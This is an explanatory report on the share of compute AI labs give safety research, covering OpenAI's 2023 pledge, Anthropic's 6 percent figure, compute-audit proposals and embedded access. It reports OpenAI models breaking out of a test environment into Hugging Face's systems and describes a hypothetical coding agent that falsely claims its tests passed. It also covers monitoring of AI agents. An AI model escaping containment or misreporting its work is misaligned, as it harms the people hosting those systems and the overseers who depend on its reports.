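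The promise had some value to OpenAI even while the compute went elsewhere. Leike told The New Yorker that setting up the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Altman had earlier talked of endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he favoured an in-house team. The usual tallies of safety funding would have included prize money for outsiders, and anyone could have checked whether OpenAI had paid it.

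### OpenAI's explanation

In mid-2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied in a letter that it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over multiple years. It said it had always meant these resources to go to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it continued to uphold the commitment. Altman made the same point publicly.

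The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so compute used elsewhere in the company could count. But it promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than AI safety, and described its existing safety work as separate. The letter also changed the period from four years to "a multi-year period". The senators had asked about a share of all OpenAI's computing resources, but the promise covered only what it had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI did not point out the difference.

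The broader description makes the pledge much easier to keep. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a lab's compute in which 4 percent goes to the classifiers that check products for misuse. In the doubling example, 4 percent of the fourth year's pool is 32 units. If the pledge was for a fixed 20 units and classifiers count as safety, OpenAI could meet it through classifiers alone, without doing any research on superintelligence.

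OpenAI gave no figures in its answer on compute. It was in the best position to settle the dispute, because its managers could know both the total and how each team used its part, while the reporters' sources probably could not. The lack of figures is some evidence against OpenAI's account, although a company may also have commercial reasons to keep such numbers private.

A better defence is that a team of 25 people could not have used a fifth of OpenAI's compute sensibly in its first year. Most of the work planned for the automated researcher could begin only after the team had built one. Even the $250 million a year implied by The New Yorker's valuation would have been $10 million per person. Starting small and expanding would have been reasonable. But this doesn't explain why leaders kept refusing requests from a team that was far below its promised share and had projects waiting.

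Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the rest of the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning its members. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his resignation shows how seriously he took the problem. He gave the shortage of compute as one of his reasons. Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence about compute because it followed the failed attempt to remove Altman.

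OpenAI presented the change as a way to bring safety closer to its other research. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the team's members into its wider research arm. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued at the time for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make much stronger models safe.

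This argument has some merit, because researchers who work beside the people training a model can test their ideas on it sooner and may find it easier to get their methods adopted. Holmes nevertheless thought that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The new structure also made the pledge harder to check, because safety researchers' jobs were now mixed in with everyone else's and there was no separate team budget to compare with the promise.

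### What a firmer promise would need

A lab could avoid most of the ambiguity by promising a minimum share of the compute it has in each quarter, so that the amount grows with its total compute and the lab can't leave it all until the end. It could measure chips by the work they can do, for example in H100-equivalents, so that old chips don't count as much as new ones. It would also have to say which work qualifies, since OpenAI's argument with its critics is largely about whether any safety work counts or only work on superintelligence.

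The lab would also have to decide who can refuse the safety team's requests for compute. At OpenAI, the executives who turned down the team's requests also oversaw the research and products that needed the same chips. A firmer rule would let the safety team claim chips up to its share without those executives' approval, and require the board to approve any exception. Hours the team could not use would go back to the shared pool, so reserving 20 percent for a small team would take little compute from other work until the team had enough work to use its full share.

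Someone outside the lab would need to check its compute figures, and the lab would need to face consequences for false ones. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to limit AI development depends on audited reports of how labs use their compute. Dean and Larsen recommend including such reports in financial disclosures or requiring them by law, so that executives would be liable for errors. OpenAI made its pledge in a blog post, with no penalty for missing it.

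Several groups have suggested how large a reserved share should be. Their percentages look similar but refer to different things. The table applies each percentage to a lab with the $50 billion of compute that OpenAI planned for 2026, half of it for research.

| Proposal | Amount for safety | Rough value per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | $0.25bn, if the total was worth $1bn |
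| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | at least a third of AI research and development budgets | $8.3bn, counting only compute |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | at least 25% of all compute, as an example | $12.5bn |
| ptd, 2026 | 25% of compute, once AI reaches a set level of capability | $12.5bn, if this means all compute |

That lab's compute budget is so large that even a 1 to 2 percent share, which the Superalignment team reportedly received at OpenAI, would be worth $500 million to $1 billion a year, several times the annual value of the original pledge.

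According to Gan's summary, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries as well as chips, so a lab could meet the target by hiring many safety researchers and giving them little compute. "Ethical use" is also broader than safety research. A company could spend part of the third on reducing bias in its products, which wouldn't have counted towards OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

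The AI Futures Project's plan is much more demanding. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government could require labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability research. Safety would then get at least 83 percent (25 of 30) of the compute that doesn't serve customers. The plan's main purpose is to slow the development of stronger models, and the government would adjust the minimums as it measured how fast capabilities were rising.

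To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the plan would require labs to publish all code and results from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. Labs would then have little reason to use that compute for capability research, because rivals could copy anything useful. The rule would do less to ensure good safety research, since a lab that didn't care about safety could fill its quota with easy, uninformative experiments and publish them all. Some valuable work, such as tests of whether a model can help make weapons, may also be too dangerous to publish in full. Lifland and colleagues call their proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week on them.

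Slowing capability research does not by itself give safety teams more chips. According to the same plan, one way to enforce a temporary pause would be to make labs use all their compute for customers, which would leave none for safety research either. Dean and Larsen, two of its co-authors, later proposed to cap the compute for capability research and move the rest to other uses. In an example from their blog post on the proposal, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a lab's compute. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Research that doesn't advance capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent. A cap is useful for gaining time, but a safety team would need its own minimum allocation to be sure of getting the freed chips.

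Other proposals would wait until AI is more dangerous. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a safety share of 25 percent that would take effect when AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and rise after that. The post gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. The 25 percent comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs at the low end. The comparison is loose because much of a plant's safety spending buys equipment whose purpose engineers already understand, whereas a lab would be funding research that might not work. ptd admits the proposal is weak compared with the AI Futures Project's, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

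The think tank IFP also favours a conditional plan, in which policymakers would encourage labs to move resources out of risky activities if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. The resources could go either to spreading the benefits of AI or to safety and resilience research, so a lab could comply by serving more customers, without giving its safety team anything. Conditional plans also delay safety research, which is a drawback if the results take years to become useful.

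Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for time and oversight rather than a fixed share of compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, which could in principle include a reserved share of compute if Anthropic promised one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, but none of them sets a minimum share of compute for safety.

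Amodei thinks slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. Whether they would do so depends partly on how much compute their safety teams get. He wrote in the first essay that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he didn't say how large that fraction was or how much of its compute it included.

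## How much compute safety work receives, and what is counted

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from measurements that Anthropic published on 17 September and described as a snapshot. Anthropic could count its own chips, so it had a better figure for total compute than the people who put the Superalignment team's share of OpenAI's compute at 1 to 2 percent.

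Safety work's six percent share of Anthropic's research compute was large in dollar terms, at roughly $13–19 million in an average week in the second quarter of 2026. This estimate assumes that between half and 73 percent of the company's compute spending, which was about $430 million a week, went to research.

Six percent of research compute is about 4.4 percent of the company's total compute if research uses 73 percent of the chips, and 3 percent if it uses half. Both figures are a little below the 5 percent that Gan, who cites the measurement, assumed as a starting point.

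Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports that safety research received about 12 percent of the compute used in AI-driven research, which AI systems largely carry out themselves. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety work.

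Both versions are arithmetically possible. If IT之家 is right that safety received 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research, then such research can use at most half of Anthropic's research compute, since 12 percent of anything larger would exceed the 6 percent that safety received overall. Safety researchers would also rely on AI agents more than their colleagues do. For example, if a quarter of research compute were AI-driven, safety would have 12 percent of that quarter and only 4 percent of the rest.

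The EconoTimes version fits better with the policies Anthropic discussed in the same analysis, which included reserving resources for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. A lab considering those policies would want to know the current level of each, and in this version those levels would be 6 and 12 percent. This is suggestive but not conclusive. On either reading, it would be a mistake to quote 12 percent as Anthropic's safety share.

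### How Anthropic's counting rules affect the 6 percent

IT之家 reports that Anthropic calls its estimate conservative, and two of Anthropic's counting rules lower the figure. It counted dual-purpose work, which improves both safety and capability, as capability research. It also excluded the compute used to run its safeguard classifiers, the models that monitor its products for misuse.

The rule for counting dual-purpose work could matter most. If such work used another 10 percent of research compute, counting all of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6 to 16 percent, and counting half would raise it to 11 percent.

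Leaving out the classifiers is easier to defend, because running a finished classifier on customer traffic is part of operating a product rather than doing research. But a measure of how much compute a lab uses to prevent harm should include it, which would raise safety's share.

Measuring a single week could push the figure up or down, because a lab's research compute changes from week to week with the large jobs it is running. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute, and its safety team does the same work every week using 6 of them. If the lab rents 50 more units for a big training run, the safety share falls from 6 percent to 4 percent. If it instead pauses 40 units of capability training, the share rises to 10 percent.

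OpenAI had such a pause a few weeks after Anthropic's measurement. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. A measurement of OpenAI's safety share during those two weeks would probably have been unusually high.

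A share of compute also differs from a share of effort. Anthropic warns against treating them as the same, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. For example, when Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, an automated system picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. Reading those 50 transcripts uses almost no compute, though it may be the most important step.

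So the 6 percent figure probably understates the share of Anthropic's researchers who work on safety. If a fifth of them did, each would have about a quarter as much compute as a colleague in capability research. That could mean safety researchers are short of compute, or that their experiments need little of it. The share of compute alone doesn't show which.

Anthropic chose the week and did the classifying itself. It describes the measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks. It has promised to admit outside evaluators, who are meant to monitor figures like this one with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if labs coordinate to slow down.

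### What other labs have disclosed

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work would add about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. According to Constantin, OpenAI promised not to bill customers for this. The figure is easy to mistake for safety's share of OpenAI's total compute, but it applies only to the monitored work. It matches the 20 percent in OpenAI's 2023 pledge by coincidence.

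The share of OpenAI's compute that monitoring uses depends on how much work the system covers. If it covers a tenth of research compute, the overhead is about 2 percent of the total. If it covered all research, the overhead would be 20 units on top of every 100, or about 17 percent of the new total. OpenAI says the system is for its riskiest work, so the true figure is presumably below 17 percent. Monitoring is closer to Anthropic's classifiers than to safety research, because OpenAI is mostly applying methods it already has.

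Apart from this overhead, OpenAI appears to have published no figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety. The same seems to be true of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, writes that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more difficulty getting resources than those at other labs. This is second-hand evidence from private conversations with an unknown number of people, and it includes no figures.

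Estimates of the whole industry's safety share therefore rest largely on one week at one company, Anthropic. It is also an unusual company, since it was founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety and still presents itself as the safety-focused lab. Applying its 6 percent to the other four companies would probably overstate their safety research, although outsiders cannot check this.

### Work that improves both safety and capability

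Training on human feedback is the best-known dual-purpose method. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method because it lets people teach an AI goals that are hard to write down.

Training with human feedback also made language models much more useful. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A lab could accurately count this training as alignment, which would raise its safety share, or more strictly as product development.

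Reliability has the same problem. Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that its program passed every test when it never ran them. Training the agent to report truthfully makes it safer, because the people supervising it depend on its reports. The same training also makes the agent easier to sell, because customers can trust it with longer tasks.

In such cases, Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

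Here is how their rule would probably apply to some typical projects:

| Project | Safety purpose | Benefit to capability | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | The model does what people intend | Large | Capability |
| Training an agent to report its work truthfully | Supervisors can rely on its reports | Customers can give it longer tasks | Capability |
| Removing weapons information from training data | The model knows less that is dangerous | Usually none | Unclear, since filtering data is on the capability list |
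| Testing whether a model can help make a weapon | The lab learns of the danger before release | Little, unless the lab reuses the test for training | Not capability |
| Looking inside a model for signs of deception | The lab may catch a model that lies | Uncertain, and perhaps years away | Depends on how remote a benefit counts |

The last row shows a gap in the definition. Dean and Larsen's rule refers to "any" positive effect, but they define the other category as research with "minimal" side effects on capability. Almost all research that improves understanding of AI models could eventually help someone build a better one, so hardly any safety research would qualify if "any" is taken literally. If "minimal" is the standard instead, someone has to decide how much benefit counts as minimal.

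In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) count everything a lab does as capabilities work except narrowly defined safety activities and narrow product development. Allowing no exceptions, they write, would be simple and impossible to evade. They allow these two because they want labs to be able to use the remaining compute to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work go uncounted.

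That preference makes sense because both definitions are for rules meant to slow AI development. If a regulator wrongly counts an interpretability project as capabilities work, the lab has slightly less room for other research, but if it wrongly counts capabilities work as safety work, the lab may continue the research the rule was supposed to limit.

The same preference produces a lower bound when it is used to measure how much safety research a lab does. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to limit compute but would be a poor way to judge a safety programme in which some of the most valuable work needs little compute. Because they exempt product development, "non-capabilities research" can also include work that isn't safety research.

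Dean and Larsen's breakdown of a lab's compute is illustrative and doesn't measure any real company. In it, capabilities research uses 64 percent of the compute, safeguard classifiers and non-capabilities research use 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle. They add another 2 percent to capabilities because it serves customers whose conversations the lab then uses for training.

The table below uses their example to calculate several possible safety shares for this lab, counting all non-capabilities research as safety research. The last two rows are also based on the assumption, which Dean and Larsen don't make, that a tenth of the capabilities research is dual-purpose.

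| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research (4) | Research compute (68) | 5.9% |
| The same plus classifiers (8) | Research compute and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |
| Non-capabilities research plus dual-purpose work (10.4) | Research compute (68) | 15.3% |
| All three (14.4) | Research compute and classifiers (72) | 20% |

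The lab could truthfully announce any of these figures without changing how it allocates compute. The 5.9 percent in the second row uses roughly Anthropic's method and is close to Anthropic's result. A lab that had promised 20 percent could meet that promise by using the definition in the last row.

This is why the wording of a reserved share matters. A lab gains by classifying borderline projects as safety if it has to reach a minimum for safety or stay below a maximum for capabilities. The classification can also have practical effects, since Gan found that promising a constant share in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

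Researchers have tried to separate safety from capability by measurement instead of definition. The main attempt was *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, which took its title from an existing term in the field for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They combined each model's scores on standard capability tests into a single capability score, for dozens of language models, and checked how closely results on safety tests correlated with it.

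Results on many safety tests closely followed models' general capabilities. More capable models did better on a popular test of truthfulness, for instance, and on tests of ethical knowledge, so a lab could improve its results on these simply by building a stronger model. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, however, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that general progress in AI doesn't solve.

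The models in that study are now far out of date, and its method has a limitation that testing newer models wouldn't remove. A correlation between two test scores shows that stronger models tend to do better on both, but not that research aimed at one improves the other. If someone invented a method that made models more truthful but no more capable, truthfulness and capability scores would still be correlated across the models that didn't use it. Conversely, research on a problem with no correlation to capability may still produce a tool that capability researchers find useful.

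So a lab couldn't use these correlations to sort its compute into safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield think the boundaries are too unclear for any classification to reflect whether an activity will improve capabilities. They settle for a rule that experts can apply consistently, even when those experts disagree about an activity's effect.

### Whether commercially useful safety work gets compute more easily

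A company might naturally be more willing to give chips to safety work that also helps its business. If so, an embedded team's total compute could be large while research with no commercial use got very little.

OpenAI's behaviour fits this. In 2023 and 2024 its managers reportedly refused requests from the Superalignment team, whose work would not have helped to sell anything soon. In 2026 it accepted an overhead of about a fifth on its riskiest work within weeks of deciding that it needed better monitoring. According to Constantin, two events led to that decision. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI slowed its training to meet new standards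 for alignment, security and monitoring, so the monitoring helped it get back to building products.

Urgency is another explanation. Compute is easier to justify for a breach that has already happened than for a danger that may be years away, whether or not fixing the breach makes money. OpenAI also had far more compute in 2026 than in 2023, and different people may have been deciding how to allocate it.

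Anthropic's figure is some evidence on the other side. The company excluded dual-purpose work, so the 6 percent went to research it classified as not also improving capabilities. Perhaps $13–19 million a week is a substantial amount for a company to put into such research. But some of this research could be commercially useful even if it doesn't make models more capable. Tests for dangerous capabilities may let a lab release a model under its own safety rules, and better defences against misuse may reassure large customers.

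Commercially useful safety work may also need more chips. A classifier that checks every customer request uses more compute as traffic grows, while an interpretability researcher can often learn a lot from one model on a few machines. A large allocation for classifiers would then reflect that need and would not be evidence of favouritism.

A proper test of the argument would compare how much compute safety researchers requested with how much they received, for projects with and without commercial value. A lab could do this from its internal records. Without that comparison, the evidence supports the narrower claim that labs find compute for safety work when they can't easily run or release their models without that work.

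A strict cap on capabilities research could reverse the advantage of dual-purpose work. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, training an agent to report truthfully would probably count towards the cap, so it would have to compete with the lab's most profitable research for a much smaller pool of compute. Interpretability might then be easier to fund than reliability. Readers could not tell from their disclosure whether this had happened, because it combines dual-purpose work with other capabilities research. Listing dual-purpose work separately would solve that and let readers calculate both the strict and the broad safety share.

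### How a lab could log, disclose and audit its compute

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is true of a company's total compute, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of power, and the company has contracts and invoices for them. How researchers use the chips is much harder to verify. Drawing on earlier work, Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

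Dean and Larsen's proposal, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, is the most detailed plan so far for doing this. It has four steps.

A lab first logs every job on its chips in one database, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for an hour). According to Dean and Larsen, what it records depends on the type of job:

- For research, the lab records who owns the job, the type of chip, the time, and the code and datasets involved. It also records which AI agent started the job, if one did, and which other jobs and agents the job started.
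- For customer use, it records the account, the model and the amount of text processed, and whether the results go into training. It keeps the transcript unless the customer has an agreement that forbids this.
- For the company's own use of its models, it records similar details and any research jobs that the model launched.
- For monitoring, it records which jobs the monitor is watching.

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. A safety researcher might ask an agent to study a flaw in a model, and the agent might launch twenty training runs. Without the links, an auditor would see twenty runs with no obvious purpose. An auditor could also use the links to catch a lab that called an agent's work safety research while the agent was generating training data for the next model.

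Next the lab converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. AI systems would do part of the sorting and people the rest. The lab also estimates how much of its compute is idle, which includes machines that are spare, broken or not yet in use. A lab could hide work by reporting the compute it used as idle, so an auditor would want to know why the idle share had suddenly gone up.

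The lab then publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks. Frequent reports would help with the problem of having only a single week from Anthropic, since readers could see how the share changed during a large training run and average it over several months. Each report would explain the method and chip conversions, estimate the error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

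It would also describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, with larger projects more likely to be in it. This is a clever feature, because 30 descriptions can reveal quite a lot. Suppose that a tenth of the compute a lab calls non-capabilities is really capabilities research. If each draw is independent, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the mislabelled projects is

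1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 5 percent is mislabelled, the chance of catching it is 79 percent, and if 2 percent is, the chance is 45 percent. A lab that cheated a little might escape detection in one report but would probably be caught over several. This assumes that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, and a lab might word the description to make that difficult.

The sample would give outsiders some idea of whether the safety research is any good, which a percentage can't do. But it is biased, because Dean and Larsen want to catch capabilities research disguised as something else and so sample only from the non-capabilities side. A reader interested in the safety share would also want a sample from the capabilities side, to see how much useful safety work the strict definition had counted as capabilities.

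Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under pressure to keep developing would have strong reasons to cheat. They think an audit with extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then.

An error of that size would be tolerable for a rule about capabilities research. If it means 6 percentage points of a lab's total compute, an auditor could still easily tell whether capabilities research used 64 percent or 20 percent. But non-capabilities research is only 4 percent of the total in the example, and safety research at Anthropic is probably about the same share, so the error could be larger than the share being measured. Verifying that a lab keeps a small safety share would therefore require a more precise audit than verifying that it has slowed down, unless the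 safety share were larger.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two kinds of evasion that don't require an outright lie. A lab could move work to compute outside the company's accounts, or classify capabilities research as something else. They want labs to state explicitly in their reports that they are doing neither. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or staff might hide things from executives.

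To discourage this, labs would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them to a channel that carries real liability. Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who is liable for errors to want staff to check the numbers carefully first, so the requirement could improve a lab's own records before any audit.

Dean and Larsen published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail. The logging and reporting seem practical, since a large lab needs similar records to manage its chips. The classification is the weak part, because an auditor can confirm that a job used 10,000 GPU-hours far more easily than they can confirm that its purpose was safety.

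### Counting publications

Publications are a much weaker guide to a lab's priorities than compute, but anyone can count them. In January 2026, Finke did so using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had a Google model, Gemini Flash 3, estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then sorted the publications into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

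The share was rising at OpenAI, slightly at Google DeepMind, and clearly falling at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mainly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI. He acknowledged that Anthropic's safety research might not have shrunk, because its product teams might just have begun to publish more.

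Readers of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which the company publishes on a separate alignment site. Finke agreed that he would need to make a second version. The omission makes Anthropic's safety share look too low. It could also be a simpler explanation for some or all of the decline, if the company moved more of its safety writing to that site over time.

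The comparison between labs has other faults. A post on a company's front page is different from a paper in an index, as Finke stressed, and a model given only titles will misclassify some of them. Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models, which it can publish freely. This lowers safety's share of its publications, even though the research doesn't compete with safety for attention in the same way.

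The most serious objection is that labs withhold most of the research that improves their best models. Finke thought successful results would at least be published after about six months. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* replied that frontier labs rarely share such research, while many still publish safety work, including work that is commercially useful.

This can greatly distort the count. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes half of the safety projects but only one in 30 of the capability projects. Readers will see five safety papers and three capability papers, so safety will seem to be 63 percent of the lab's research when it is 10 percent. If the lab then publishes even less of its capability work, its apparent safety share will rise further without any change in its research.

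## What safety teams gain besides a share of the chips

Besides chips, safety researchers at a frontier lab get access to unreleased models, internal systems and the engineers who built them. They can also hand much of their work to AI agents without paying the public price.

### Unreleased models and model weights

A safety team that studies a model before release may find a flaw while the company can still retrain the model or hold it back. It can also test the company's training systems, as OpenAI did after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), most of the chips running reinforcement learning on Astra, its newest class of models, were used to test new safety and security measures between 20 July and 6 August. No outside group could have done this work, because it required both the model and OpenAI's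 training environment.

Employees can lose access too. In August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. The number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, and a 17.2 percent increase in those models' allocation made up for about 85 percent of the drop. A safety project that had to use Astra itself couldn't switch.

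Outside researchers usually wait for a model's release and then study it by sending prompts through its public interface. A few evaluators get much deeper access by agreement, though they can't always share what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative.

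Embedded teams can also get a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. With the weights, a researcher can record the model's internal activity, alter that activity, and see how the answers change. Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, can show when a behaviour first appeared. A public interface normally offers none of this. Outside researchers rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Some open projects, including EleutherAI's Pythia, also publish checkpoints, but Pythia's models are tiny by current standards.

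Sparse autoencoders are an example of a tool that researchers can build only with access to the weights. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, in which many concepts are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a direction that represents one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the text. The method is called sparse because nearly all the strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to work out what it represents.

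Even when a company publishes such tools, outsiders may lack details that its employees could get by asking a colleague. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several published sets, including Qwen Scope, a set for Alibaba's models. Qwen Scope leaves out unusually large activations but doesn't specify the cutoff, so the researchers had to try three, at 5, 10 and 20 times the typical size.

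### Infrastructure and engineers

Frontier labs have software that spreads one job over thousands of chips, restarts it after a failure and stores the results. An embedded team can use this software to retrain a large model with one change, or to add a measurement to a training run that is happening anyway. Outside groups can rent chips and use free software, but they have to make everything work together themselves. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, relied on open-source packages for loading models, training the autoencoders and scoring the results. These packages are good enough for small experiments, but they don't let an outside group repeat part of a frontier training run.

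The engineers who built a model may know why its data changed halfway through training, or that an odd result comes from a known bug. AI agents are taking over some of the help that engineers used to give. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

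An outside group can use the same kind of agent to fix its own code, so this advantage is probably shrinking. But the group can't use the agent to explain a lab's training run without access to the lab's code and records.

### Anthropic's argument for close contact

*Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026) repeats a claim from the company's earlier essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier AI systems. One main reason to believe this is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers with only weaker models could spend years on the wrong problems. The other is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The conclusion suits Anthropic because it gives a company worried about AI a reason to build frontier models, but the arguments for it still deserve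 an answer.

One of Anthropic's own experiments supports the second reason. In April 2026 it published a project in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score had a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Results were measured as a fraction of the distance between them:

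gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean a result of 65 percent.

Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in about a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a normal week. More importantly, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as Anthropic acknowledges. An outside group with only small models might have reported 97 percent and never learned of this problem.

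Research on open-weight models is the main evidence against the argument. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied whether models prepare internally for something they will write later, and found that this ability grows with model size. That fits Anthropic's view that larger models behave differently. But the study showed the effect of size by comparing open models from the Qwen-3 family, using tools that other people had already trained and published, and did not need the largest model available.

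*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) also studied open models, with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Its method trains a small add-on that helps a model describe its own internal features in words. The researchers used a closed model, Claude Sonnet, to write topic descriptions for their data, but any paying customer can do that. This kind of work doesn't require access to anything that frontier labs keep private.

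So Anthropic's claim is too strong as a general rule. Researchers can invent methods and discover new kinds of behaviour on open models. But an outside group, however many chips it has, needs access to the frontier model itself to find out whether a method still works on it or whether that particular model has a dangerous flaw.

Researchers can sometimes work closely with a lab's staff without joining the lab permanently. Anthropic, for example, offers funded four-month fellowships with mentorship from its staff. Four months is enough for a small project, but a fellow who finds something worth pursuing may have to continue afterward without the company's resources.

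### What individual safety projects cost

Few embedded safety teams publish how much compute a project used. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did for Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The paper, *Gemma Scope* (2024), reports that the work used over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), it used about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models studied.

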